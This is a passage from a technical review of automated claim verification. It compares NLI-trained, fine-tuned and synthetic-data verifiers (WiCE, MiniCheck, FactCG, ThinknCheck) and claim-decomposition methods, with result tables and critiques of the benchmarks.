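As the sinking boats example showed, NLI labels assume that both sentences describe the same situation. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an SNLI example in which the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction, which is right only if both sentences are about the same road.

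A fact-checker cannot assume that a sentence from a search result is about the subject of the claim. To find out what NLI models do in this situation, Chen and colleagues built a test set called RefNLI:

1. They took claims from FEVER and VitaminC and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each with BM25.
2. A RoBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets compared each claim with every sentence in the passages.
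3. They kept cases in which the model had chosen entailment or contradiction although the sentence did not come from the correct Wikipedia page, and drew a random sample of 1,143.
4. They labeled the sample themselves, with an extra label for pairs whose verdict depends on whom or what the sentence refers to.

The model was clearly wrong on most of them. The correct label was neutral for 905 pairs, contradiction for 66, entailment for 37 and "ambiguous" for 135. In one neutral pair that the model called a contradiction, the claim is that Wales has a large region rich in coal, and the retrieved sentence is about deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place.

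Chen and colleagues then trained T5-Large on different NLI datasets and scored each version on the pairs with a clear label. The table below gives counts for 1,008 pairs, calculated from their precision and recall figures. The last row shows the results for a large language model that received eight worked examples instead of this training.

| Training data | Unrelated pairs labeled neutral (of 905) | False contradictions | False entailments |
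|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 199 | 676 | 32 |
| MNLI | 382 | 506 | 19 |
| ANLI | 606 | 255 | 49 |
| VitaminC | 610 | 225 | 76 |
| Five datasets together | 488 | 326 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 819 | 67 | 23 |

False contradictions are by far the more common mistake, and they would be serious for a system that tells readers a claim is false. But they don't lower scores under WiCE's two-way scoring, which counts both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "not supported". Only false entailments can make a verifier accept an unsupported claim. These are rarest in models trained on MNLI, which do poorly on WiCE, and more than twice as common in models trained on ANLI, which do best. Mistaken reference therefore can't explain why some training sets work better than others on WiCE.

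It may still contribute to false alarms on long pages. MNLI's 19 false entailments are 2% of the pairs that weren't entailed, and ANLI's 49 are 5%. Error rates like these make a verifier unreliable when it checks 120 separate sentences under the MAX rule. But they overstate the danger on an ordinary page, because another NLI model had already misclassified every RefNLI pair. A page that Wikipedia cites for a claim is also usually about the right person or event, unlike most search results.

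Chen and colleagues confirmed that training data contribute to the problem. They removed the entailment and contradiction examples whose two sentences shared very few words, because those labels probably depended on assuming that both sentences described the same situation. After training on the rest, the model labeled 69% of the neutral pairs correctly, up from 54%. However, the remaining entailment examples share more words with their premises on average, which could strengthen the shortcut that HANS exposes.

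### Several facts and several sentences

*MiniCheck* reports that older checkers also fail to consider every fact in a claim and to combine information across sentences. Its example is an interview about air travel. One speaker says that airlines blame weather and labor problems, which they claim are outside their control. Another answers that the airlines do control these things, then concedes the weather and insists only on labor. A machine-written summary claims that experts disagree with the airlines about both. To catch the error, a verifier has to check the two causes separately and notice that the second speaker withdrew the objection about weather.

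*MiniCheck* tests the ability to check multi-part claims with two sets of about 2,000 artificial examples each. For one set, GPT-3.5 split human-written claims into facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences. When one sentence of a pair was left out, the document no longer supported the claim. For the other set, GPT-4 summarized parts of real documents, and the researchers removed sentences from those documents one at a time to see which facts lost their support. The same fact can be supported in one example and unsupported in another, so a model can't succeed by looking at the claim alone.

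The test included both versions of SummaC, QAFactEval, AlignScore, and FT5-ANLI-L, which was trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples. All of them did worse than a model the same size as FT5-ANLI-L trained on only 7,000 artificial examples, even when those examples came from the other set. Models trained on examples that GPT-4 produced in a single step did not learn the same skill. A model trained on one simplified set did worse than chance on the harder test.

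This is good evidence that ANLI doesn't teach models to combine sentences, but the comparison favors the models trained on artificial data. GPT-4 helped write and label both sets, so they share a style even though the procedures differ. Three researchers also rechecked 40 examples of each kind and, after settling their disagreements, found that about one label in five was wrong.

*MiniCheck* also reports how much the artificial data help on real claims. Its best model averaged 74.7 in balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, but only 59.9 when trained on 21,000 ANLI examples alone. On WiCE, it fell from 72.2 to 61.5. With a separate threshold for each dataset, the full version averaged 75.1 and the ANLI-only version 69.1, which narrowed the gap from 14.8 points to 6.0. The artificial data improved the model's ranking of claims, but they helped more by moving its scores to the correct side of the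 0.5 threshold.

### What share of the gap each cause explains

On whole WiCE claims, the best off-the-shelf model scores 19.0 points lower than people on F1 and 16.9 points lower on accuracy. The results for T5-3B divide this gap into three steps.

| Step | F1 after the step | Share of F1 gap | Accuracy after the step | Share of accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: trained on ANLI, MAX rule | 64.3 | | 75.1 | |
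| Further training on WiCE | 72.1 | 41% | 79.1 | 24% |
| Annotators' evidence sentences | 78.0 | 31% | 84.4 | 31% |
| Remaining distance to people | 83.3 | 28% | 92.0 | 45% |

The shares depend on the order of the steps. Giving the annotators' sentences to the model trained only on ANLI did not visibly improve its results on whole claims, so retrieval accounts for 31% only once a model has learned to judge this kind of evidence. If using fewer chunks also helped, retrieval's share would be even smaller.

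Training on WiCE gives the model a label for partial support, examples of real errors and longer passages, and it may also weaken the shortcuts learned from NLI data. No experiment on WiCE separates these effects, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from hypothesis cues or from reliance on word overlap. The number of facts in a claim can't be the main cause, because the ANLI model is 14.8 points less accurate than people even on single subclaims, nearly the same gap as on whole claims.

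The remaining gap, between people and the oracle model, is the least certain, because one more human mistake on a supported claim would have made their F1 scores almost identical.

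## Fine-tuning on verification data

Further training on WiCE brought T5-3B closer to human performance, but it still did much worse than people. More data might have helped, but the WiCE training set has only 1,260 claims and labels are expensive. Three workers read each claim and were paid $0.75 each, so ten times as much data would have cost at least $28,000. Later teams mostly had language models write their training examples.

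### Labels for chunks

WiCE's labels describe how a claim relates to a whole page, but T5-3B reads one chunk at a time. Kamoi and colleagues used the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence to give each pair of claim and chunk its own label:

- "Supported" if the page supports the claim and the chunk contains all the marked sentences.
- "Not supported" if the chunk contains no marked sentence.
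- "Partially supported" in every other case.

This doesn't solve the problem of scattered evidence. If the marked sentences fall into two chunks, both chunks are labeled "partially supported", and a model that learned these labels perfectly would still reject a claim that the page supports. The best fine-tuned model accepted most of the supported test claims, so either such cases are rare in WiCE or a low threshold makes up for them. A chunk can also get the wrong label when a page repeats a fact. If a date appears twice and the workers marked only one occurrence, the chunk with the other counts as "not supported".

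T5 generates text, so the team trained it to answer with a single letter: "e" for entailed or supported, "p" for partially supported and "n" for not supported or neutral. ANLI examples use the same letters plus "c" for contradiction, so the team could train a model on ANLI and then on WiCE without changing the output format. Each run took 25,000 steps of 32 pairs, or 800,000 pairs. WiCE's claims and subclaims yield only about 33,000 different pairs, assuming about seven chunks per page, so a model trained on all of them would see each one about 24 times in a full run. The team measured accuracy on the development set every 1,000 steps and kept the best version.

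### What training on WiCE changed

| Training data for T5-3B | Piece | Claim accuracy | Claim F1 | Subclaim accuracy | Subclaim F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, then WiCE | Sentence | 62.8 | 58.0 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| WiCE only | Chunk | 77.1 | 65.3 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| ANLI, then WiCE | Chunk | 79.1 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| People (50 claims) | | 92.0 | 83.3 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

On whole claims, adding WiCE to the ANLI training data closed 24% of the gap between the model and people in accuracy and 41% of the gap in F1. On subclaims, it closed 36% of the accuracy gap and 35% of the F1 gap. Training on both datasets gave claim accuracy two points higher than training on WiCE alone, which could be due to chance, but the improvement in F1 is statistically significant.

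The numbers of accepted claims, worked out from accuracy and F1 as before, show where the gain came from.

| Training data (chunks) | Supported claims accepted (of 111) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 247) | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 80 | 58 | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| WiCE only | 77 | 48 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
| ANLI, then WiCE | 97 | 61 | 81.3 | 88.2 |

Training on 1,260 WiCE claims worked about as well as training on ANLI's 163,000 examples. Training on both worked clearly better, and the whole improvement over ANLI alone came from accepting 17 more supported claims. The model also accepted slightly more unsupported claims. A different threshold could explain part of this shift, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also rose by eight points. Most WiCE claims require inference from the page, and training on ANLI alone probably left the model too strict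 about claims supported only that way.

People's balanced accuracy is between 85.7 and 95.0, so by that measure training on WiCE closed a third to three fifths of the gap to human performance.

Even after training on ANLI and WiCE, the model that checked one sentence at a time was right on fewer claims than a program that rejects every claim. This is partly due to the labeling rule. Most claims have several marked sentences, so hardly any single sentence can be labeled "supported" for a whole claim, and the training data contains very few positive examples.

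### The flat learning curve

Kamoi and colleagues also trained T5-3B on smaller portions of WiCE and found that its performance was levelling off as the training set neared full size. They suggest that either this model and procedure had reached their limit or further improvement would take far more data.

There is some evidence for each. Giving the model the annotators' evidence sentences improved its verdicts with no extra training, so part of the limit lies in how the procedure finds evidence. But the model trained only on WiCE could still improve, since training it on ANLI first added almost seven points of F1.

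The curve is too imprecise to show whether more training data would help. On 358 test claims, an accuracy of 79% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a gain of one or two points from each doubling of the data would look flat. Those gains could still add up over the almost five doublings between 1,260 claims and 35,000.

### MiniCheck's artificial examples

*MiniCheck* tested that larger scale with machine-written data. Its training data include 7,000 examples of each of the two artificial kinds described earlier.

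One set starts from about 400 Wikipedia sentences that cite web pages, the same kind of material as WiCE. One of them states that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were by then staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people. The procedure was as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, one about the people staying there and one about the stadium's capacity.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which establish it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence gives the old figure of 1,500 and the other reports that a renovation doubled it.
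3. GPT-4 writes a short passage that includes all four sentences without drawing the conclusions. The passage never mentions the number 3,000.
4. GPT-4 writes further passages, each with one of the four sentences left out. Without the renovation, a reader learns only that the stadium could hold 1,500, so the passage no longer supports the claim.
5. The researchers pair each passage with the whole claim and with each fact alone.

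| Passage | Whole claim | Over 5,000 people are staying there | The stadium holds 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the renovation | Not supported | Supported | Not supported |
| Without the old capacity | Not supported | Supported | Not supported |
| Without the number of people | Not supported | Not supported | Supported |

A claim with *n* facts can give up to 2*n* + 1 passages and 2ⁿ − 1 statements, since the researchers also combine facts into partial claims. Pairing them gives up to 15 examples from a claim with two facts and 49 from one with three. In practice there are fewer, because the researchers discarded the 53% of shortened passages that, according to GPT-4, still supported their claim after a sentence was removed.

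The other set pairs artificial claims with real text from about 300 news articles. GPT-4 summarizes each third of an article in one sentence, and GPT-3.5 splits the summary into facts. The researchers then delete the sentences of that third one at a time, and GPT-4 judges which facts still have support. One summary puts the possible cost of film delays at $500 million. The article gives $400 million of this in one sentence and $100 million in another, so deleting either sentence leaves the total unsupported. The researchers also pair each summary with the other two thirds of its article. In this case, the opening third estimates the cost at $400–600 million, and the example is labeled "supported".

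The researchers judged about one label in five to be wrong, but their own first answers matched the verdicts they later agreed on only 85% to 88% of the time. Whether some of the labels are wrong is a matter of opinion. For example, one claim says a couple married in a Scottish village where, according to the passage, they lived after they married.

### What 35,000 examples achieved

The best MiniCheck model, Flan-T5-Large with 770 million parameters, trained on the 14,000 artificial examples and on 21,000 ANLI examples that had fooled ANLI's own models. Adding more of ANLI did not help. The examples with real news documents came last in training, and the researchers suspect that this order keeps the model from adapting too closely to machine-written passages.

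The same model trained on all of ANLI averaged 61.4 balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, and MiniCheck averaged 74.7. The table sorts the ten datasets by the size of the gain.

| Dataset | All of ANLI | MiniCheck | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA | 63.0 | 85.2 | 22.2 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 51.2 | 69.9 | 18.7 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 60.1 | 77.3 | 17.2 |
| ClaimVerify | 58.3 | 74.6 | 16.3 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 57.4 | 73.6 | 16.2 |
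| AggreFact-XSum | 60.0 | 74.3 | 14.3 |
| REVEAL | 77.5 | 86.2 | 8.7 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 67.7 | 74.7 | 7.0 |
| ExpertQA | 52.2 | 59.0 | 6.8 |
| WiCE | 67.0 | 72.2 | 5.2 |

Scores improved least on WiCE, although half of the artificial data started from Wikipedia claims. Training on ANLI already carried over to WiCE better than to most of the other datasets, which left less room for improvement. REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT have short documents and short claims, so training models to combine sentences helps less there. All eight large language models in the same test scored between 56 and 60 on ExpertQA, which suggests a problem with its labels or documents.

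The amount of training data mattered much less than the kind. AlignScore, an earlier checker trained on 4.7 million examples from many language tasks, averaged 70.4. After further training on only the 14,000 artificial examples, it averaged 72.7.

Bespoke Labs, a company that prepares training data, then scaled up the recipe to train a model with seven billion parameters, *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*. According to its model card, the company kept the mix of 21,000 ANLI and 14,000 artificial examples but had a larger open model, Llama 3.1 405B, write the artificial ones. The new model can read up to 32,000 tokens at once, so most documents no longer need chunks or the MAX rule. It scores 77.4 on the current LLM-AggreFact, which has one more dataset than the version on which MiniCheck scored 74.7.

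The model card and LLM-AggreFact's web page both credit much of the gain to the company's careful data selection. Neither source is neutral, since Liyan Tang and Greg Durrett, who built MiniCheck with Philippe Laban, were also on the company's team. The model's size, the length of text it can read and who wrote the data all changed at once, and the model card reports no test that separates their effects.

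### Claims that need longer chains of facts

MiniCheck's examples may be too easy because a verifier has to follow too few linked facts to confirm each claim. Confirming that a company's founder was born in Oslo takes two links, from the company to the founder and from the founder to the birthplace. For *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o draw a graph of the people, things and relations in each document, then counted the connected links behind each supported claim. They compared MiniCheck's news-based claims with RAGTruth claims, which language models wrote while doing three ordinary tasks.

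| Links needed | MiniCheck's artificial claims | Descriptions of data | News summaries | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 22.6% | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| 3 or more | 6.4% | 25.2% | 20.6% | 16.1% |

To narrow this gap, Lei and colleagues picked chains of three or four links from the graphs of MiniCheck's news documents and had GPT-4o write a claim that mentions everything in the chain. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4o removed one link from the document. The removal determines the label, so no model has to judge the example, but the label will be wrong if the document states the same link elsewhere. This produced 2,068 examples. Another 14,646 came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. A language model turned each question and answer into a statement.

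The team added these examples to MiniCheck's data and trained the same kinds of small model. The resulting checker, also called FactCG, beat GPT-4o on LLM-AggreFact with fewer than a billion parameters. However, Lei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset, using labelled examples from that dataset. A user with a new kind of document wouldn't have such examples. Separate thresholds helped SummaC-Conv far more than MiniCheck, so it is hard to predict how much they would help a new checker.

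Seo and colleagues instead used a language model to build chains of facts from Wikipedia. The model took a fact from one article, generated a question about it, and found the answer in another article. For instance, the fact that computers can execute programs led to the question of what a computer program is. After several rounds, the model combined the facts into one statement. To make a statement unsupported, the team removed some of the articles or changed a detail.

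They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one on 57,000 ANLI examples and one on the same examples plus 25,200 of the new ones. Both versions learned to reproduce answers and explanations generated by the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The scores below are macro F1 on the examples that remained after the team audited the labels for errors and ambiguity. The overall score is not an average of the other columns.

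| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact's datasets | SciFact | CoverBench | Hover | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ANLI only | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ANLI and chains of facts | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| o1 with nine worked examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 | 88.7 |

Fine-tuning on the new data closed 56% of the gap to o1 on Hover, whose claims need facts from several articles, and 45% on CoverBench, which includes tables and other structured documents. On the datasets from LLM-AggreFact, it closed only 7%. Better reasoning over several facts therefore did little for ordinary claims. o1 stayed at least four points ahead everywhere.

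The ANLI-only version matched the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck overall, which complicates the case against NLI data. Flan-T5-Large trained on all of ANLI had finished 13 points behind the original MiniCheck. The tests differ, but training on ANLI appears to hurt a model much less when the model is already capable. The ANLI-only version also learned from a far stronger model's answers and explanations, which the older NLI-trained models did not have.

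### Training a model to give reasons

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a verifier to write a short explanation before its verdict. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's explanations on the 24,100 LLM-AggreFact development examples where GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the human label. The comparison included a version trained on the same examples without the explanations. It also used SciFact and GSMClaims, a set of 2,634 claims that the team made from school arithmetic problems. Half of those claims are true, so guessing scores 50%.

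| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact (balanced accuracy) | SciFact (balanced accuracy) | GSMClaims (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 77.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on verdicts only | 57.5 | 21.7 | 49.4 |
| ThinknCheck | 78.1 | 64.7 | 52.2 |
| ThinknCheck-Science | 79.2 | 66.4 | 61.0 |

The explanations appear to add 20.6 points on LLM-AggreFact, but the verdict-only version is a suspiciously weak baseline. Training it on 24,100 examples added less than two points to untrained Gemma's score of 55.7. The smaller MiniCheck models, with 355 million parameters, were also trained to give only verdicts, and they averaged almost 73 on the ten original datasets. Seo and colleagues also found that their model did equally well with and without written reasoning. Explanations probably do help a model as small as Gemma, but by less than 20.6 points.

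ThinknCheck narrowly beats MiniCheck, but the comparison is not fair. The development and test examples come from the same datasets, so ThinknCheck could learn from the development examples how each team of annotators treats borderline cases. Bespoke Labs chose its data sources for MiniCheck independently of the benchmark.

Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a score for a correct verdict in the right format. This lowered the result from 78.1 to 74.2. The model drifted towards accepting any claim that repeated phrases from the document, the same shortcut that HANS exposed in older NLI models. Accuracy was highest for explanations of medium length, while very short ones tended to go with wrongly accepted claims and very long ones with wrongly rejected claims. Harder claims may draw longer explanations, so length isn't necessarily the cause.

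### Do the gains carry over?

Fine-tuning on data from the target domain teaches a model what is specific to that domain, such as how strictly to read a claim and where to set the threshold, but it may not teach anything more general. Kamoi and colleagues tested their WiCE-trained models only on WiCE, so their results don't show whether training on 1,260 Wikipedia claims would improve a checker of news summaries or medical answers.

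MiniCheck is the best evidence that gains from fine-tuning can carry over to new datasets, because its models improved on all ten datasets without training on any of them. Most of those datasets contain short explanatory prose that language models wrote, so the gains are less certain on other kinds of text. On arithmetic, ThinknCheck and the larger MiniCheck model did barely better than guessing.

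ThinknCheck-Science was trained on an additional 398 arithmetic claims and 614 claims from SciFact, and scored 61.0% on GSMClaims. Rao and colleagues don't state whether they removed the 398 arithmetic claims from the test set. If they didn't, a model that had memorized those claims and improved on none of the others would have scored about 59%.

The SciFact scores are also weak evidence of transfer. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy in the table is 50.0, which is what a verifier would score by always giving the same answer, yet Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 89.8 for MiniCheck on their SciFact sample. The differences in samples and measures are too small to explain that gap. The verdict-only model's score of 21.7 is worse than guessing and may mean that many of its answers were unreadable. ThinknCheck's lead of almost 15 points over MiniCheck on SciFact therefore shows little about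 how well either model checks scientific claims.

Results on artificial errors can also overstate progress. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) had language models plant nine kinds of error in accurate summaries, such as swapped names, reversed cause and effect, and forecasts reported as fact. They trained models on 15,660 examples to identify the evidence, name the type of error and correct the sentence. The better of these models scored 92.3 on the paper's own test of 519 examples, which were made in the same way and then checked by people. The best general-purpose language model, GPT-4o with one worked example, scored 64.7.

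Bai and colleagues then tested their model on FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people had labeled the errors. It scored 77.2, against 77.1 for the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 with one worked example and 76.5 for GPT-5 with none. FRANK's error types overlap, so the team scored only whether a model recognized that a summary contained an error. The team's own test also requires the right error type, so scores on the two tests aren't comparable. The model's lead over the best general-purpose model fell from almost 28 points on the team's test to 0.1 on FRANK, where nobody had planted the errors, even though the training documents included news articles. Part of the drop may come from the simpler scoring, which doesn't reward a model for learning the team's error types.

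## Splitting claims into parts before checking

*Decomposition* changes the verifier's input and, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the verifier itself unchanged. A language model splits the claim into subclaims, the verifier judges each one, and a rule combines the verdicts. This requires no training examples, and it could help the MAX rule when evidence is scattered, because each subclaim can match its own chunk.

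### One claim from start to finish

Kamoi and colleagues call their method Claim-Split and illustrate it with a sentence about the Statue of Liberty. According to the sentence, a broken shackle and chain lie at her feet while she strides forward, in memory of the recent abolition of slavery. The check has three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the sentence. A sensible split has three subclaims: the shackle and chain lie at her feet, she is walking forward, and the shackle and chain commemorate the abolition of slavery.
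2. The verifier scores every subclaim against every chunk of the evidence document and keeps the highest score for each.
3. A formula turns the three scores into one score for the whole sentence, which the verifier compares with a threshold.

Suppose that the document is a visitor guide in three chunks, which describes the statue but doesn't explain the chain. The scores might be:

| Subclaim | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Highest |
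|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broken shackle and chain lie at her feet | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| She is walking forward | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| The shackle and chain commemorate the abolition of slavery | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The verdict now depends on the formula. The table below compares three formulas on these scores and on a second set, where the guide does explain the chain but the verifier gives that subclaim only 0.4.

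| Rule | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.73 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the arithmetic mean accepts the unsupported sentence because two good scores make up for a bad one. The minimum rejects it, but it also rejects the supported sentence in the second column. Like Laban and colleagues before them, Kamoi and colleagues found the minimum too sensitive to single mistakes, so they settled on the harmonic mean as a compromise. For *m* subclaims with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, it is

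*m* / (1/*s*₁ + 1/*s*₂ + … + 1/*s*ₘ)

A low score has a large reciprocal, so it lowers the harmonic mean much more than it would lower an ordinary average. The effect weakens as the number of subclaims grows. If one subclaim scores 0.1 and all the others score 1, the harmonic mean is 0.18 for two subclaims and 0.40 for six. For ten it is 0.53, and the claim passes. WiCE's claims have at most six parts, but a machine-written biography can have dozens.

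*CREDENCE* (2026), which tests splitting with a fine-tuned NLI model, describes its rule for combining subclaim labels inconsistently. In one passage the claim receives the label that most of its subclaims have, and in another a single refuted subclaim refutes the claim. These rules give opposite verdicts for a claim with two confirmed parts and one refuted part.

### What gets lost in the split

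Mechanical Turk workers checked how GPT-3.5 split 700 Wikipedia claims into subclaims. For 92.3% of the claims, the subclaims covered everything in the original, and 97.7% of the subclaims stated their part correctly. 8.6% of the claims had a mistake of either kind, so about 0.9% had a wrong subclaim but no missing information.

Kamoi and colleagues examined 30 of the mistakes. Some were simple, such as dropping a phrase in parentheses or an opening clause, and a better prompt would probably prevent them. Others are harder to avoid. One sentence states that Elisabeth Murdoch, a former executive of the broadcaster BSkyB, set up the production company Shine Limited after leaving broadcasting. GPT-3.5 produced one subclaim about Murdoch setting up the company and another about her quitting, neither of which kept the word "after". A page reporting that she founded the company first and quit later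 would support both subclaims, so the false sentence would pass. A correct split would have kept the two events in one subclaim.

In another case, the claim is that Howard lives in London with his wife Cerys, a doctor. The subclaims include where he lives and what his wife does, but not that they live together.

Omissions like these can only make a verifier more lenient, because it never checks the missing information. A wrong subclaim can make it stricter, because the document may not support something the claim never stated. The WiCE test set uses corrected splits, so splitting probably works better there than it would with uncorrected ones.

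### The gains and losses on WiCE

Kamoi and colleagues ran five trained models on the WiCE test claims, first whole and then split. For T5-3B trained only on WiCE, splitting raised AUROC from 82.0 to 88.0 and accuracy from 77.1 to 82.4. For T5-3B trained only on ANLI, accuracy fell from 75.1 to 71.5, although AUROC rose from 80.2 to 83.2.

The numbers of accepted claims, calculated from accuracy and F1 as in earlier sections, explain the apparent contradiction. Each cell shows the number for whole claims first, then for split claims.

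| Model and training data | Supported claims accepted (of 111) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 247) | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, ANLI | 85 → 97 | 79 → 93 | 72.3 → 74.9 | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| T5-3B, ANLI | 80 → 91 | 58 → 82 | 74.3 → 74.4 | 80.2 → 83.2 |
| T5-3B, DocNLI | 86 → 87 | 108 → 81 | 66.9 → 72.8 | 72.5 → 77.5 |
| T5-3B, WiCE | 77 → 84 | 48 → 36 | 75.0 → 80.6 | 82.0 → 88.0 |
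| T5-3B, ANLI then WiCE | 97 → 86 | 61 → 44 | 81.3 → 79.8 | 88.2 → 89.7 |

When claims were split into parts, the ANLI-trained T5-3B accepted 11 more supported claims and 24 more unsupported ones. Accuracy fell because the test set has more than twice as many unsupported claims as supported ones, while balanced accuracy barely changed. Because the model accepted more claims of both kinds, a different threshold might have prevented the drop in accuracy.

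Splitting claims raised AUROC for all five models, but the increase was statistically significant only for T5-Large and for the T5-3B models trained on DocNLI alone and on WiCE alone. The strongest model gained the least. Splitting also brought the model trained only on WiCE almost level with the unsplit model trained on both datasets (80.6 against 81.3 in balanced accuracy), so splitting seems to make up for some missing training.

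WiCE is a favorable test for splitting, even apart from the corrected splits, because a verifier that splits claims follows the same procedure that produced the gold labels.

Kamoi and colleagues also tested the two ANLI-trained models on the 500 longest claims in VitaminC, the 500 longest in PAWS (sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning), and one-sentence news summaries from FRANK. The paper's two sets of AUROC figures for these datasets disagree. For T5-3B on PAWS, one set shows a loss of 0.7 points and the other a gain of 3.2. Both sets show gains for both models only on VitaminC, where the smaller model gained more.

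### Little change on a wider benchmark

*MiniCheck* reports a broader test on the original ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact. The test used the WiCE project's splitting prompt but a stricter rule, under which a claim passes only if the verifier accepts every subclaim. FactCheck-GPT's claims were already single facts, so they were not split.

The table gives balanced accuracy before and after splitting, on average and on two of the datasets. AlignScore and QAFactEval are older checkers, and the last three rows show MiniCheck models built on different base models.

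| Verifier | Average of ten datasets | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 → 75.6 | 66.7 → 70.1 | 80.4 → 77.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 → 69.1 | 51.1 → 62.4 | 62.8 → 64.8 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 → 58.8 | 65.2 → 65.2 | 54.3 → 50.9 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 → 71.5 | 52.4 → 65.6 | 66.0 → 63.9 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 → 64.6 | 54.3 → 61.7 | 62.5 → 59.1 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 72.7 → 73.2 | 63.7 → 65.0 | 67.6 → 66.9 |
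| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 72.6 → 72.7 | 64.2 → 59.9 | 69.4 → 75.0 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 74.7 → 73.3 | 69.9 → 65.9 | 72.2 → 72.9 |

The averages barely change, but individual scores rise and fall by much more. GPT-4 gained 5.6 points on ClaimVerify, the set of answers by AI search engines, and lost 2.8 on WiCE. The loss on WiCE could be due to chance, since it is equivalent to rejecting only about six more supported claims.

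AggreFact-CNN's summaries average 58 words, the longest claims in the benchmark. Splitting them into parts raised the scores of three of the four older checkers by 7 to 13 points but lowered the scores of two of the three MiniCheck models by about four. The MiniCheck models had already learned in training to check several facts at once, which could be why splitting added mistakes without helping them.

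Splitting claims about doubled the cost of checking the test set with GPT-4, from $107 to $212, and *MiniCheck* advises against it unless it clearly improves accuracy. The experiment did not include either of the verifiers trained only on NLI data, and it used only the strict rule that Kamoi and colleagues had found too sensitive.

Studies of claims about numbers also disagree on whether splitting helps. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of such claims, reports that splitting raised macro F1 by 31.6%, although some splits were too fine and others not fine enough. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting claims into yes-or-no questions made a language model's verdicts worse. Some questions concerned minor aspects of the claim and drew the model's reasoning away from the main point. The model also wrote several chains of reasoning per claim, which already covered different aspects,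 so the questions added little.

### Errors in splitting and weak verifiers

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) investigates the conflicting results on splitting claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that splitting can break a claim into too many pieces and remove context, which makes it harder to find evidence and reach the right verdict. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 paper as showing that splitting helps weak verifiers more than strong ones, because weak ones benefit more from simpler input.

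The second finding agrees with the WiCE results, where the model with the most training gained the least, and with the gains of older checkers on AggreFact-CNN. It isn't a reliable rule, though, because SummaC-Conv had the lowest average of the eight verifiers in the *MiniCheck* test and lost more than any other.

Splitting mistakes are probably too rare to explain everything. At the rate Kamoi and colleagues measured, they affect fewer than one claim in ten, and most make the verifier more lenient. They matter more when a splitter produces dozens of subclaims. Magomere and colleagues found that a widely used prompt, written for the biographies in FActScore, produced many overlapping subclaims, including trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

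### Matching the pieces to the verifier

Lu and colleagues suspected that verifiers differ in the size of subclaim they handle best. To test this, they took single facts that people had labeled in machine-written biographies and repeatedly merged them in pairs to make claims of up to 16 facts. They also cut single facts into fragments that are nearly always true, such as "String exists" from a fact about a poetry collection. For each size they measured the verifier's confidence, defined as the absolute difference between its probabilities for "true" and "false".

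Each verifier was most confident about claims of a different size. When given retrieved passages as evidence, a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters was most confident about single facts, an older seven-billion-parameter Llama model about claims with two facts, and a T5-3B model trained on biographies about claims with four. Since confidence correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88), Lu and colleagues trained a small program to decide when to split a claim further, rewarding it whenever splitting made the verifier more confident.

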